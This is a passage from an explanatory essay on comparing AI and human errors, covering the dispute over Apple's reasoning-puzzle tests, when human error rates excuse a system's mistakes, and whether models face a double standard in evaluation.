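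Lawsen was right about another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. It has no solution with six or more pairs and three seats, but Apple had counted those cases as failures. Apple dropped them from a later version of its paper, and replied that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though three pairs need only 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with four seats. It did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work, so the number of moves wasn't the main difficulty.

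Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the training data probably includes such programs. Both may be right. A model that can write the program but can't list the moves resembles one that can define a rhyme scheme but can't write in it. Lawsen considers listing the moves typing, while Shojaee and colleagues consider it part of reasoning, and testing more puzzles of the same kind won't settle that disagreement. The models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier, so the point at which they failed is weak evidence of where current models would fail.

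### When the comparison excuses an error

People also use the analogy to excuse a program's errors, arguing that nobody should complain when a program misses tumours if doctors miss them too. Whether that is reasonable depends on several things the comparison leaves out.

The fact that people make the same error doesn't show how often it happens. A system that errs at half the rate of a clerk but handles 20 times as many cases makes ten times as many errors.

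Another is whether the errors coincide. A second radiologist will catch many of the tumours that the first one missed, but a second copy of the same program will catch none if it gives the same answers. Even a program from a different company may help less than expected, since models share many errors. People's errors can coincide too. Most of the clinicians the Chapmans surveyed read the same false sign into drawings, so a second opinion from one of them would have been little use. When engineers find a fault in a program, though, they can sometimes correct every copy at once, which nobody could do with the clinicians.

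Errors also matter less if someone catches them. If a person gets 4% of answers wrong and colleagues catch nine in ten of those errors, 0.4% of the answers stay wrong. If a model gets 1% wrong and colleagues catch only one error in five, 0.8% stay wrong. People know roughly where their colleagues go wrong but have had much less practice with models.

"Everybody makes mistakes" excuses a nurse who took reasonable care. The excuse only makes sense for someone who could take care, explain what happened and do better next time. Freire and colleagues describe AI systems as tools that can act with some autonomy but don't thereby have moral responsibility. If so, any excuse for a system's error has to come from the company that built it or the hospital that installed it. They would have to show that they tested the system properly, and nurses' mistakes are not evidence of that.

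### Is there a double standard?

The complaint that machines face a double standard covers two disputes. One is about what a machine should be able to do before anyone uses it, and here a stricter standard is often reasonable. Someone who makes one mistake in 370 sums is good at arithmetic, but a calculator with the same error rate would be unacceptable.

The other dispute is about what we can infer about a model's abilities from its errors, and there, holding models to a different standard than people needs a justification. Millière and Rathkopf observe that psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence to explain both people's failures and their successes, while researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to explain away good results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this asymmetry with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial,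 which it takes to include holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet either.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) presents the problem as a choice. Linguists traditionally ignore people's grammatical slips when they describe what people know about their language. If a model's slips also come from interference between processes, it may be reasonable to overlook some of those too. But if people's slips are a fair guide to what they know, they should count against people when both take the same test. Ignoring slips only in people or only in models needs further argument. A critic could argue, for example, that people usually notice and correct their slips, but researchers would have to test this on both people and models.

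The standard can also be too lenient to machines. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises readers to check who the humans were whenever an AI has outperformed them. He gives the example of a study that took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers, and put them to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. This shows that ChatGPT wrote better replies than doctors did on an internet forum, not that it gives better advice than a doctor who can examine the patient. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) propose a framework for measuring human performance more rigorously in such comparisons. A better baseline could favour the machine if the old one was an idealised expert, or count against it if the old one was a doctor answering on Reddit.
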